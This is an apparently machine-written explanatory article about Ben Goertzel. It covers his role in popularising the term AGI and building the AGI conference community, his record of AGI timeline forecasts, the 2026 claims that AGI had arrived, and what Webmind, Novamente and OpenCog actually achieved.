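# Ben Goertzel's influence on AGI research and the criticisms of his track record

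## Who is Ben Goertzel, and how did he help make AGI a field of research?

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American mathematician, AI researcher and entrepreneur who has worked on machines with general intelligence since the 1980s. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in Philadelphia, taught at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and then moved into the software industry. He is best known for spreading the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and for launching an annual conference on the subject. He has also led a string of companies and projects:

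- Webmind, a New York company that was building an "AI Engine" when it closed in April 2001.
- Novamente, the company and AI system that followed Webmind from 2001.
- OpenCog, an open-source project that grew out of Novamente's design and code in 2008.
- SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that runs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), which Goertzel co-founded in 2017.
- Hyperon, the later rewrite of OpenCog, with its own programming language, MeTTa.

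AGI means AI that can learn and reason across many kinds of task at about the human level or beyond, while narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess. In the *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, the organisers argued that most researchers had spent decades on narrow systems and should return to the field's original goal. Goertzel already held this view as a student. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he told Luke Muehlhauser that he chose a doctorate in mathematics partly because the AI departments of the 1980s did mostly narrow work.

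### Where the term came from

Goertzel acknowledges that he did not coin "artificial general intelligence". The earliest known use is in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence" might both arrive in the first decades of the twenty-first century, and that rival powers would then feel pressure to start arming first. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes Gubrud's definition in its collection of rival definitions. He meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations".

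The phrase entered AI research separately, through the search for a book title. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, Webmind's former head of research and development, were editing a collection of papers on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this was too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI, and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind in the late 1990s, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

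In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but found it better than the other suggestions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but Goertzel and Pennachin saw two drawbacks in that term. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive a name for a program that played chess as well as IBM's Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Psychologists also already used "general intelligence" for the "g factor" that IQ tests try to measure.

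Accounts differ on who suggested the term. In the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI*, Goertzel said that it was either Legg or the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, and that both may think they invented it. Elsewhere he names Legg alone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also names Legg alone, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. Legg is a co-author, so the paper is more his own account than an independent check, but he and Goertzel, the two people best placed to know, mostly agree.

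Springer, the publisher, lists the hardcover of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) as published on 30 November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. Goertzel usually gives the book's year as 2005, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives it as 2007. Goertzel has given both 2009 and 2010 for his first meeting with Gubrud. The earlier year is right, because he places the meeting at the second AGI conference, held in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009.

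### Building a community

Before about 2002, Goertzel thought it hopeless to gather researchers around "real AI". He later changed his mind, and told Muehlhauser that a main goal of bringing them together was to make it easier to "attract a lot of money or volunteer research collaborators" for his own projects, although he also wanted to encourage other people's. Money was scarce, and in *Goertzel vs Epstein* he describes approaching hundreds of possible funders over the decades. One was the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Goertzel now regrets accepting his gifts, which included $10,000 for an AGI conference.

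Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, pushed to organise the field. He met Goertzel while filming a documentary, and Goertzel persuaded him that AGI could solve the biology of ageing. From 2005 Klein tried without success to raise money from investors for Goertzel's research. He concluded that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general, and that funding would follow. Goertzel says that he would not have thought of running conferences without Klein.

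The result was a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006 (Wang and Goertzel, 2006). Klein handled the logistics and Goertzel invited researchers he knew. Entry was free, and the two men, mostly Klein, covered the costs. In a later talk, Goertzel (2007) described the workshop as probably the first large encounter between academic AI researchers and radical futurists. Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM attended, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Hugo de Garis, who wanted to evolve artificial brains in hardware. Goertzel was struck by how little the two groups differed. He found that many of the academics privately wanted to build general intelligence but kept quiet for fear of harming their reputations.

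The papers from the workshop became a second book, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel edited with Pei Wang, another former Webmind employee. In the preface he gave Klein "the lion's share of thanks". The book contains a survey of some seventy definitions of intelligence and a questionnaire about AI designs, answered by four researchers including Goertzel and Wang. Several chapters report on Novamente. One describes a simple experiment in teaching the system to play "fetch" in a simulated world, a modest result compared with the book's stated goal of human-style general intelligence.

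The first full conference met at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008, and Wang, Goertzel and Franklin edited its proceedings. Goertzel wanted it open to every technical approach because he thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one favoured method. The *AGI-08 Conference* programme was similarly broad. John Laird spoke on Soar, a long-running design for how memory, goals and reasoning fit together in one system. Sergey Pankov presented a workable approximation to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Other speakers covered transfer learning (using what a system has learned on one task to help with another), logic, neural networks and the ethics of lethal robots. Goertzel gave the opening review, co-wrote three papers and chaired the panel on future directions.

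The AGI conference series grew slowly. *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) reports that about 100 people attended the 2009 conference in Arlington. Goertzel had chaired it and admitted in the report that he could not judge its success objectively. That conference received 67 submissions. The 2011 conference received more than 100, and the organisers accepted 27% of them as full papers, according to the AGI Conference's *Accepted Papers* (2011).

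Two institutions formed around the meetings. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* began in December 2009 under Wang, whom Goertzel credits for it. Wang chose to publish a small number of good papers, and Muehlhauser remarked in the interview that the journal had been quiet for most of its history. The AGI Society, a nonprofit registered in Delaware in 2011, runs the conferences and owns the journal. Goertzel is its chair and Wang is vice chair.

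The Society scheduled the nineteenth conference for 27 to 30 July 2026 at San Francisco State University. The AGI Society's *Events* page lists speakers from well outside computer science, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the psychologist Alison Gopnik. The organisers put yearly attendance at over 500, including people who watch online, and call the conference the world's "most prestigious" gathering of its kind. It is still a small conference, and its largest paper prize in 2025 was $1,250.

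### What reached the leading laboratories

Major AI companies now use the term AGI. OpenAI's charter defines its mission in terms of AGI, and in a DeepMind paper, Burnell and colleagues trace the term through Goertzel and Pennachin's book. IBM credits Goertzel with popularising it. But Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had proposed the phrase himself, so he could have brought it to the laboratory independently of the book and the conferences. Goertzel's contribution was to adopt the phrase, put it on a book cover and keep using it in public for years when few others did.

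Goertzel's part in making the field legitimate is harder to trace, but some of the evidence is good. Google staff attended the AGI conference in 2009, and in August 2011 Google hosted it at its headquarters in Mountain View. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, was an invited speaker and shared the opening remarks with Moshe Looks. Looks had co-written a paper with Goertzel for the Memphis meeting, and he helped to edit the 2011 proceedings, which Google lists among its publications as Schmidhuber, Thorisson and Looks (2011), *Artificial General Intelligence. Proceedings of the 4th International Conference*. Google's involvement therefore came at least partly through one of Goertzel's collaborators. Academics had been embarrassed to raise the topic in 2006, but in 2012 *AI Magazine*, published by the field's main American scientific society, carried Adams, Arel and colleagues'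 *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which Goertzel co-wrote.

Later speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, in 2014, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in 2010 and 2025. The big laboratories use both methods. Tatiana Shavrina, a research manager at Meta, gave a keynote in 2025, and Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) reported that the 2026 line-up included Google DeepMind researchers. None of the past speakers highlighted in AGI Society's *The AGI Conference Series* (2026) is from OpenAI or Anthropic. Giving a keynote also doesn't prove that the speaker was influenced. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he used these invitations to draw in people who did not think of themselves as AGI researchers and would not have submitted a paper.

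The strongest personal link is Legg, who worked for Goertzel at Webmind, a company that took general intelligence seriously in the 1990s, when few did. Legg then did a doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who devised the AIXI model, and went on to DeepMind. It is less clear how much the Webmind job shaped him. He developed the formal idea most closely tied to his name, the definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with Hutter. Goertzel gave such work an outlet. Hutter wrote for the first AGI book, and the second includes Legg and Hutter's survey of definitions.

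Goertzel's own technical ideas had much less influence. Novamente relied on a form of probabilistic logic alongside other methods, while the leading laboratories built their models from large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. When Burnell and colleagues defined the parts of general intelligence in 2026, they cited the 2006 book for the name and an early definition, but took the parts themselves from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. One paper cannot rule out other influence, but this one comes from the laboratory with the closest personal tie to Goertzel.

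Goertzel told Muehlhauser that "there is no way to assess" the effect of his community-building, because nobody knows how AI would have developed without it, but his best estimate was a "serious impact". Some of his own evidence suggests a smaller one. He described an upsurge of interest that was "waiting to happen", and in his 2007 talk he noted that mainstream AI conferences had begun to hold workshops on human-level intelligence and that Nick Cassimatis had edited an issue of *AI Magazine* on it. Some kind of revival was therefore under way before the Memphis conference. Goertzel and Klein added a regular meeting place and a name, at a time when organising one meant spending money and losing some standing among their peers. They probably brought the revival forward, but it is much less likely that it depended on them.

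### The objection to the word itself

Some critics think that spreading the term did not serve science. In *The Myth of AGI* (June 2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI "a vague signifier" that helps technology executives collect investment and public money while avoiding accountability. As evidence, they cite the variety of definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admits he has no one-sentence definition, and a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. They argue that the definitions tend to suit whoever offers them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had gone further in 2024, calling AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere",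 which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes with approval.

The second half of AI Now's verdict is historically wrong. Researchers were using the term at technical conferences more than a decade before it became valuable to chatbot companies, and in 2006 using it could damage an academic's reputation. But there was a promotional motive early on, since Goertzel says he built the community partly to raise money for himself. He also accepts most of the criticism that the term is vague. He argues that "artificial" suggests a tool, that no real system is fully "general", and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. On the podcast he said that the three words were "all bad" and that the term had caught on because people with a technical background understood it immediately.

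Defenders of the term reply in different ways. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) separates a rigorous research field from the hype around it and gives a working definition of AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan and carry out useful experiments. This definition is clear enough to debate, but there are already dozens of others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about what machines can do will probably never settle what counts as general intelligence, because people who agree about what a system did still disagree about whether it qualifies.

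Burnell and colleagues have the best answer to this complaint. They accept it and replace a single verdict on whether a system is AGI with measurements of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system tasks for each faculty that it had not seen before, and an outside party would audit the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's score on each faculty is the share of those people it outperforms, and the ten scores make up its profile. The profile could show that a system beats most people at reasoning but few at learning, which the label "AGI" would not show. They admit that good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

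The profile addresses vagueness much better than promotion, because companies don't have to use it before making an announcement. In September 2026, the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. The AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test, and added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

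## What did he predict about when AGI would arrive, and how did the predictions turn out?

Goertzel has given dates for AGI since at least 2001. He said or implied that it might exist by 2002, 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2024, but nobody had built it by any of those years. How much this counts against him depends on what kind of statement he was making. A project schedule gives the date by which a team expects to finish a system. A conditional forecast applies only if some condition is met, such as enough funding. A plain forecast gives the likely date under whatever effort people actually make. The dates that have passed all came from a schedule or from conditional forecasts, and the dates in his plain forecasts have not yet arrived.

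### The dates and their conditions

Shortly before Goertzel's first company, Webmind, closed in April 2001, it announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely because an investor had pulled out. In the same notice, the company said it had intended its AI Engine to show "true human-level intelligence" and had planned to complete it in mid-2002.

His best-known date comes from a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". The Singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which AI improves itself beyond human intelligence and change becomes very fast. In another talk, published early the next year, Goertzel (2007) was more careful, remarking that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft could not say how long the next version of Windows would take. He estimated that emulating the human brain would take until about 2040,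 because nobody understood how it produces higher thought. He thought computer science methods could quite possibly get there by 2020, given a concerted funding effort. He admitted that this date would seem arbitrary, since he had no time to explain his reasoning, and joked that 2020 "has a nice ring to it". He said his own Novamente project could do it in five years if it had enough money and everything went right.

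At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Goertzel said he had seven years left on his ten-year prediction. The New Atlantis (2009), blogging from the event, noted the caveat: "it was ten years if we really tried. Darn." Goertzel used the ten-year figure again in the title of his December 2014 essay collection, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try*.

By 2024, Goertzel had dropped the condition. In *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, Al-Sibai reported Goertzel's closing remarks at a summit in Panama. The headline was bolder than the speech, in which Goertzel said that human-level AI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030, that it could arrive in 2027, and that "nobody has a solid knowledge" of the date. Later that year, in an interview for TechRadar's *'Well the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad'*, he predicted it would take three to five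 years.

His two most recent forecasts differ slightly. In January 2026, his best guess was 2027–28 (Goertzel 2026, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*). In a May debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he agreed that 2029 was still a good estimate and allowed for 2027 or 2032, according to the transcript Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

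| When he said it | Claim | Condition | Implied date | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2001 (Webmind) | AI Engine complete, with human-level intelligence as the aim | None stated | Mid-2002 | Schedule | Missed; the company closed first |
| 2006 | Ten years to a positive Singularity | "If we really, really try" | 2016 | Conditional | Date passed |
| Early 2007 | Novamente could reach AGI in five years | Enough funding, and everything goes right | About 2012 | Conditional | Date passed |
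| Early 2007 | AGI quite possible through computer science | Concerted funding | 2020 | Conditional | Date passed |
| Early 2007 | AGI by emulating the brain | None, unless another route gets there first | About 2040 | Plain | Open |
| 2009 | Seven years left | As in 2006 | 2016 | Conditional | Date passed |
| December 2014 | Ten years to the Singularity | As in 2006 | 2024 | Conditional | Date passed |
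| Early 2024 | Three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | None | 2027–2032 | Plain | Open |
| Late 2024 | Three to five years | None | 2027–2029 | Plain | Open |
| January 2026 | "Possible, not probable" in 2026; best guess 2027–28 | None | 2028 | Plain | Open |
| May 2026 | About 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | None | 2029 | Plain | Open |

The Webmind schedule is the clearest miss. The company's closure partly excuses it, but the date was probably far too early even for a healthy company. In the 2007 talk, more than four years after the AI Engine was due to be finished, Goertzel estimated that his programmers had implemented about 40% of its successor, Novamente. The comparison is rough because people had worked on Novamente in their spare time for most of the project, but it still suggests that the work remaining in 2001 would have taken much longer than a year.

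### Did the ten-year forecast fail?

The 2006 forecast was that AGI would arrive within ten years if people really tried. It is false only if people did try and the ten years passed without AGI. In the debate, Shapira suggested to Goertzel that he had been "kind of a decade early". Goertzel pointed to the condition in the title. When Shapira concluded that "we didn't try hard enough", Goertzel replied, "The species certainly didn't." He said the people who controlled the money only began to try after ChatGPT startled them.

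Goertzel was already making this point in the 2007 talk, when he said that a concerted funding effort was "really not the case right now". Novamente had only just acquired three full-time staff. This was clearly not a civilisation trying its hardest, so his forecast has not been refuted.

That is a low bar, though. Goertzel did not say how much money, how many researchers or how much time it would take to "really try", so a forecaster could explain any miss by saying that the effort fell short. He also applied the condition inconsistently. If the ten years only start when people begin trying, there were still ten years to go in 2009, but he had already subtracted three. Going back to ten in 2014 fits the condition better, but a forecast that stays ten years away until somebody funds the work cannot help anyone plan.

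Goertzel could have given his five-year forecast a test that didn't need a huge research programme by listing what Novamente should be able to do once his team had built 60% or 80% of it. If the team had reached those stages and the abilities hadn't appeared, the forecast would have looked weaker, however little money he had. In early 2007 the system was still learning to play fetch, and its teachers were checking whether it remembered that a hidden object still existed.

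Goertzel told Shapira that humanity is "really trying" at last, with trillion-dollar companies working on AGI. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, ten years of trying would end in late 2032. If AGI has not arrived by then, he will no longer be able to blame a lack of effort.

If AGI does arrive, that will support the 2006 forecast only in part, because today's researchers have far better computers. In the same debate, Goertzel praised Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 had forecast human-level AI by 2029 from the growth of computing power. Goertzel thinks events have roughly followed that path, with AI approaching human abilities as processing power approaches the brain's. But if AGI needed hardware on that scale, paying for more software research in 2006 would probably not have produced it by 2016. Goertzel's answer is that the world could have had much better chips if it had really tried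 to make them in 1995. That extends the forecast's condition to the whole semiconductor industry, whereas at the 2009 summit he asked for money and C++ programmers.

Shapira conceded that more effort might have brought AGI forward by a few years, then asked how Kurzweil had known how hard people would try. Goertzel replied that Kurzweil's curves already included people's habit of investing heavily only after a technology has proved itself. Goertzel's own early dates did not account for that habit. Suppose that in 2006 a serious effort would have given a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, but there was only a 5% chance of such an effort. The chance of getting AGI that way was then 2.5%. Goertzel told his audiences about the 50% chance, but the title of his talk left them to guess how likely the effort was.

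He now recalls telling Kurzweil at the time that he agreed about 2029. It is unclear from the 2007 talk whether he did. He gave the dates 2020 and about 2040 there, and introduced them as a "potshot" at some of Kurzweil's predictions about AI. He may have expected 2029 if the funding never came.

### How other forecasters did

People were predicting that AI would arrive soon long before Goertzel did. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. Goertzel's prediction of ten years was bolder than that, even with the condition he attached.

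Others later erred in the opposite direction, predicting AGI too late. Shapira recalled that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI around 2050 until chatbots improved, and that he had thought much the same. If AGI arrives in 2029, the 2050 forecasts will have been 21 years too late and Goertzel's date of 2016 will have been 13 years too early. This comparison favours Goertzel because it ignores his condition and when each person made their prediction. But it shows that the sceptical majority predicted the date no better than he did.

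Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and Todd's own numbers were too low. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and it would have been a good rule to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18. The 2016 date was still wrong, but these results make Goertzel's forecasts since 2024 look much less eccentric.

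Goertzel's forecasts are also less unusual now. By the time of the Panama summit, Shane Legg was giving even odds of AGI by 2028, a forecast he had held for more than a decade, and Geoffrey Hinton had said five to 20 years, "without much confidence". In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecast earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It now expects that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This forecast is conditional, as Goertzel's are, but outsiders could probably tell whether such a slowdown had happened. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so it has reached dates close to Goertzel's for different reasons.

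### Has AGI already arrived?

Even the open forecasts may be hard to score, because some people say AGI has already arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

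Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He was hardly a neutral judge, because, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. He had also said in March that AGI "has already been achieved", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

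Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things "that an eight-year-old can do". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but accused Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. Marcus had helped write one definition of AGI, then judged Astra by ten harder tasks from a bet.

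The AGI Society responded by comparing Astra's results against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. When the software preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The benchmark's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

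The Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for some older proposals, including Turing's imitation game. Its list also includes Goertzel's Robot Student Test, in which a robot must enrol at a university and earn a degree as human students do. Several proposed dimensions of intelligence had no direct result for Astra. The Society also warned against combining different systems' achievements. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

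The Society did not declare that AGI had arrived, and its comparison has no named author, so it can't be taken as Goertzel's own verdict. He does not seem to have given one on Astra, and his closest statements came earlier. In August 2025 he called GPT-5 Pro "a remarkable technical achievement", but TechRadar's *GPT-5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI* made clear that he did not think it was AGI. In May 2026 he still expected AGI to be about three years away.

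One of his smaller forecasts already looks right. In January, Goertzel expected AI to contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems during 2026, possibly including the Clay Millennium Prize problems. Astra has since helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, as Fried reported, and OpenAI has announced its proof for Navier–Stokes, one of the Clay problems. Most of his other predictions for the year, such as that AI would make art that surprises the people who built it, are too vague to score.

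### The date and the route

If Brockman and Huang are right, Goertzel's "possible, not probable" for 2026 would look reasonable, and his best guesses would have been a year or more too late. His view of how AGI would arrive would look less accurate. In January he wrote that further scaling of large language models "likely won't deliver this breakthrough", and named his own Hyperon project among the alternatives. He told Shapira that language models could be a valuable component of an AGI, as a "knowledge oracle", but could not be its centre in their current form. He said they lack a grounding in observed reality, several kinds of memory, real creativity, and the ability to keep learning after training without losing what they already know.

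He has a partial defence. Developers of the best current products connect language models to memory stores, tools that run code and programs that check proofs, and Goertzel sees this as a step towards the mixed systems he has long advocated. He cites the 600,000 lines of code that leaked from Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, which he calls "neural-symbolic hackery". The defence has some force against anyone who claims that scale alone was enough. But the companies built these products around a large language model, while Goertzel wants the model to plug into a separate reasoning system.

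In the same debate, Goertzel predicted that his own group would reach AGI first. Shapira asked whether he would speed up all AI research if he could, and Goertzel said yes, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway." This forecast leaves less room for argument, since it will have failed if a large company reaches AGI before he does, whatever the date.

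## What have his AI systems been shown to do?

Goertzel's prediction that his own group will reach AGI first depends on systems he has been building since the 1990s. Webmind's AI Engine, Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon each combine several AI methods in one program, in the hope that the methods will help each other. Individual parts have done useful work, but it is much less clear that combining them works as Goertzel hopes.

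### Webmind in April 2001

Goertzel (2001) described the AI Engine in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, written a week after Webmind closed. He had based it on his "psynet model", which treats a mind as a large population of small software agents that recognise patterns in each other and create new agents. His first prototype, in 1994, did little and used up the computer's memory. He started again in Java in 1997, and Webmind's Brazilian office rewrote the core in late 1999 and early 2000. At one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil.

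Version 0.5, which the team completed at the start of 2001, had more than 750,000 lines of code and was the first version in which all the modules ran together across many machines. It was "hundreds of times too slow to even seriously teach it". It was also hard to tune, because it had hundreds of parameters that affected one another, such as how speculative its reasoning should be. The slowness made tuning even harder, because the team could not run enough experiments to find good settings.

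Goertzel still called the system "¾ finished". He can only have meant the software, because nobody had yet been able to teach it much. The team planned for "Baby Webmind" to learn by interacting with people in a simulated world of files and directories, and then to understand a phrase like "moving to a new house" by analogy with moving a file. They had not got this working, so the unfinished quarter included the step that was supposed to turn a large program into a mind. Goertzel had also believed in 1999, before the rewrite, and again at the end of 2000 that they were nearly finished. His best reason for optimism was that one engineer had just rewritten the most critical parts of the engine's thought process in about 5,000 lines of C. He expected such changes to make the engine several orders of magnitude faster.

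Webmind's products got further than its AI Engine. The Market Predictor combined news with price data to forecast markets. Goertzel reported good early tests, but found it almost impossible to persuade buyers that any such system worked. The Classification System sorted documents into categories. Goertzel claimed it was 98% accurate, compared with 40–60% for its competitors, but did not describe the test. The product's few customers included the American office of a major Swiss bank. Both products used parts of the AI Engine's code but ran without the full engine, so their results are weak evidence about general intelligence.

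Goertzel blamed bad luck for part of the collapse, but wrote that blaming all of it on luck would be "a cop-out". He admitted that he had lacked experience of large-scale software engineering, underestimated how long the work would take, and scattered his staff too widely around the world. He also thought the company had been slow to turn its code into products, should have hired better marketers even if that meant having a few fewer scientists, and learned too late that customers would pay for help in using the software. He was much less critical of the research. In his view, there had been no real way to speed it up, and rival AI teams had all run into dead ends.

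### How OpenCog works

Webmind spread its processing across many independent agents. Novamente put its knowledge in one central store and ran separate processes over it, which suited ordinary computers better, according to *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023). OpenCog kept that arrangement.

The store is called Atomspace. A node in it might stand for "cat", and a link might record that cats are animals. Links can join several nodes at once and can also point to other links, so the system can store a statement about a statement, such as "Tom believes that cats are animals". Nodes and links can carry numbers, including probabilities. Three of the main processes that work on this memory are:

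- **Probabilistic logic networks (PLN)**, which draw uncertain conclusions from the links already in the store.
- **MOSES**, which evolves small programs. It tries many variations, keeps those that best fit its training data, and builds the next round from them.
- **Attention allocation**, which raises or lowers the importance of each item, so that the other processes spend their time on what matters now.

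A game character learning to fetch a ball might use all three. Attention allocation would prioritize the ball and similar objects, MOSES would search for a sequence of actions, and PLN would use what the character already knew about sticks to guess which sequences were worth trying first.

PLN's deduction rule shows how the reasoning works. Suppose that 20% of the animals in a zoo are birds, 90% of the birds can fly, and 30% of all the animals can fly. In one enclosure, 80% of the animals are birds. What share of the animals in that enclosure can fly? If A means "in the enclosure", B means "bird" and C means "can fly", the rule is:

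P(C|A) = P(B|A)P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B)P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

P(C|A) means the probability of C given A. The first part of the formula covers the enclosure's birds and equals 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The fraction at the end is the share of the zoo's non-birds that can fly. Flying birds make up 18% of the zoo's animals, which leaves 12% for flying non-birds. Non-birds make up 80% of the zoo, so the share that can fly is 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15. They make up 20% of the enclosure and add 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so P(C|A) is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75.

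The rule assumes that once you know whether an animal is a bird, knowing that it lives in this enclosure doesn't change the probability that it can fly. If all the birds in the enclosure are penguins, PLN's answer is still 75%, although at most 20% of the animals there can fly. Such errors can build up over a long chain of deductions. One critic who thought the overall architecture was right called the choice of PLN a critical mistake. He would have used Bayesian networks, which explicitly record which facts depend on which others.

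### What the parts have done

The virtual pets came closest to using the whole design. After Novamente's early lessons in fetch, developers used OpenCog to run a virtual pet in an online world called Multiverse. By about 2011 they were also using it to control a small humanoid robot, the Nao, in a Chinese laboratory, while a team in Hong Kong had a two-year grant to work on game characters. In these projects, OpenCog controlled something that had to perceive and act. But a pet's sensible behavior does not show which components produced it. To find out, the developers would need to compare the pet with a simple scripted one, and with versions of itself that each had one component switched off.

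Webmind first tried to learn language by extracting patterns from texts, but Goertzel wrote that "this didn't work very well". The company then turned to rules written by linguists, which he considered only a partial solution. OpenCog's language component, RelEx, also relied on rules. Large language models have since learned language from text, using far more data and computing power than Webmind had. Goertzel and colleagues report that Novamente had "some limited practical deployments" in language processing and signal analysis.

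In biology, researchers have used Atomspace to store data about genes, proteins and chemical reactions in the body. This shows that it is a flexible and useful database, but storing biological knowledge is much easier than reasoning about it. A vision component called DeSTIN could recognise handwritten digits, but this was also a single component doing a narrow task that many other programs could do.

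### The critics and the developers

In January 2019 the programmer Matt Mahoney reviewed the first ten years of OpenCog, whose 2011 timeline had put full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021. Mahoney wrote that after quick early progress, DeSTIN and MOSES had never run on hardware powerful enough to get past toy problems. He described RelEx as brittle, with no good way of learning from ordinary text. He also wrote that Atomspace did not distribute well across several computers and had never integrated the other components as intended, and that investors and developers had lost interest.

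Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, thanked Mahoney for a "very nice post" and wrote that they were "on the same wavelength". This doesn't necessarily mean he agreed with every detail, but he had already made a similar point about resources, comparing AGI research to astronomy, in which anyone can look at the sky through binoculars but important discoveries need something like the Hubble telescope. The 2023 paper also supports part of Mahoney's review, since Goertzel and his co-authors acknowledge in it that OpenCog had problems with scale and ease of use.

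In his reply to Mahoney, Goertzel conceded that OpenCog had attracted less money and progressed more slowly than he had hoped. He maintained that the architecture was sound and said work on it was continuing at SingularityNET. He pointed out that neural networks had also disappointed their inventors in the 1960s and 1970s, before funding and suitable hardware arrived. This is a fair warning against dismissing an idea for being slow to succeed, but neural networks were already reading handwritten numbers on bank cheques in the 1990s, long before the largest investments. Their supporters could therefore point to a method that worked on a small scale and ask what it would do on a larger one.

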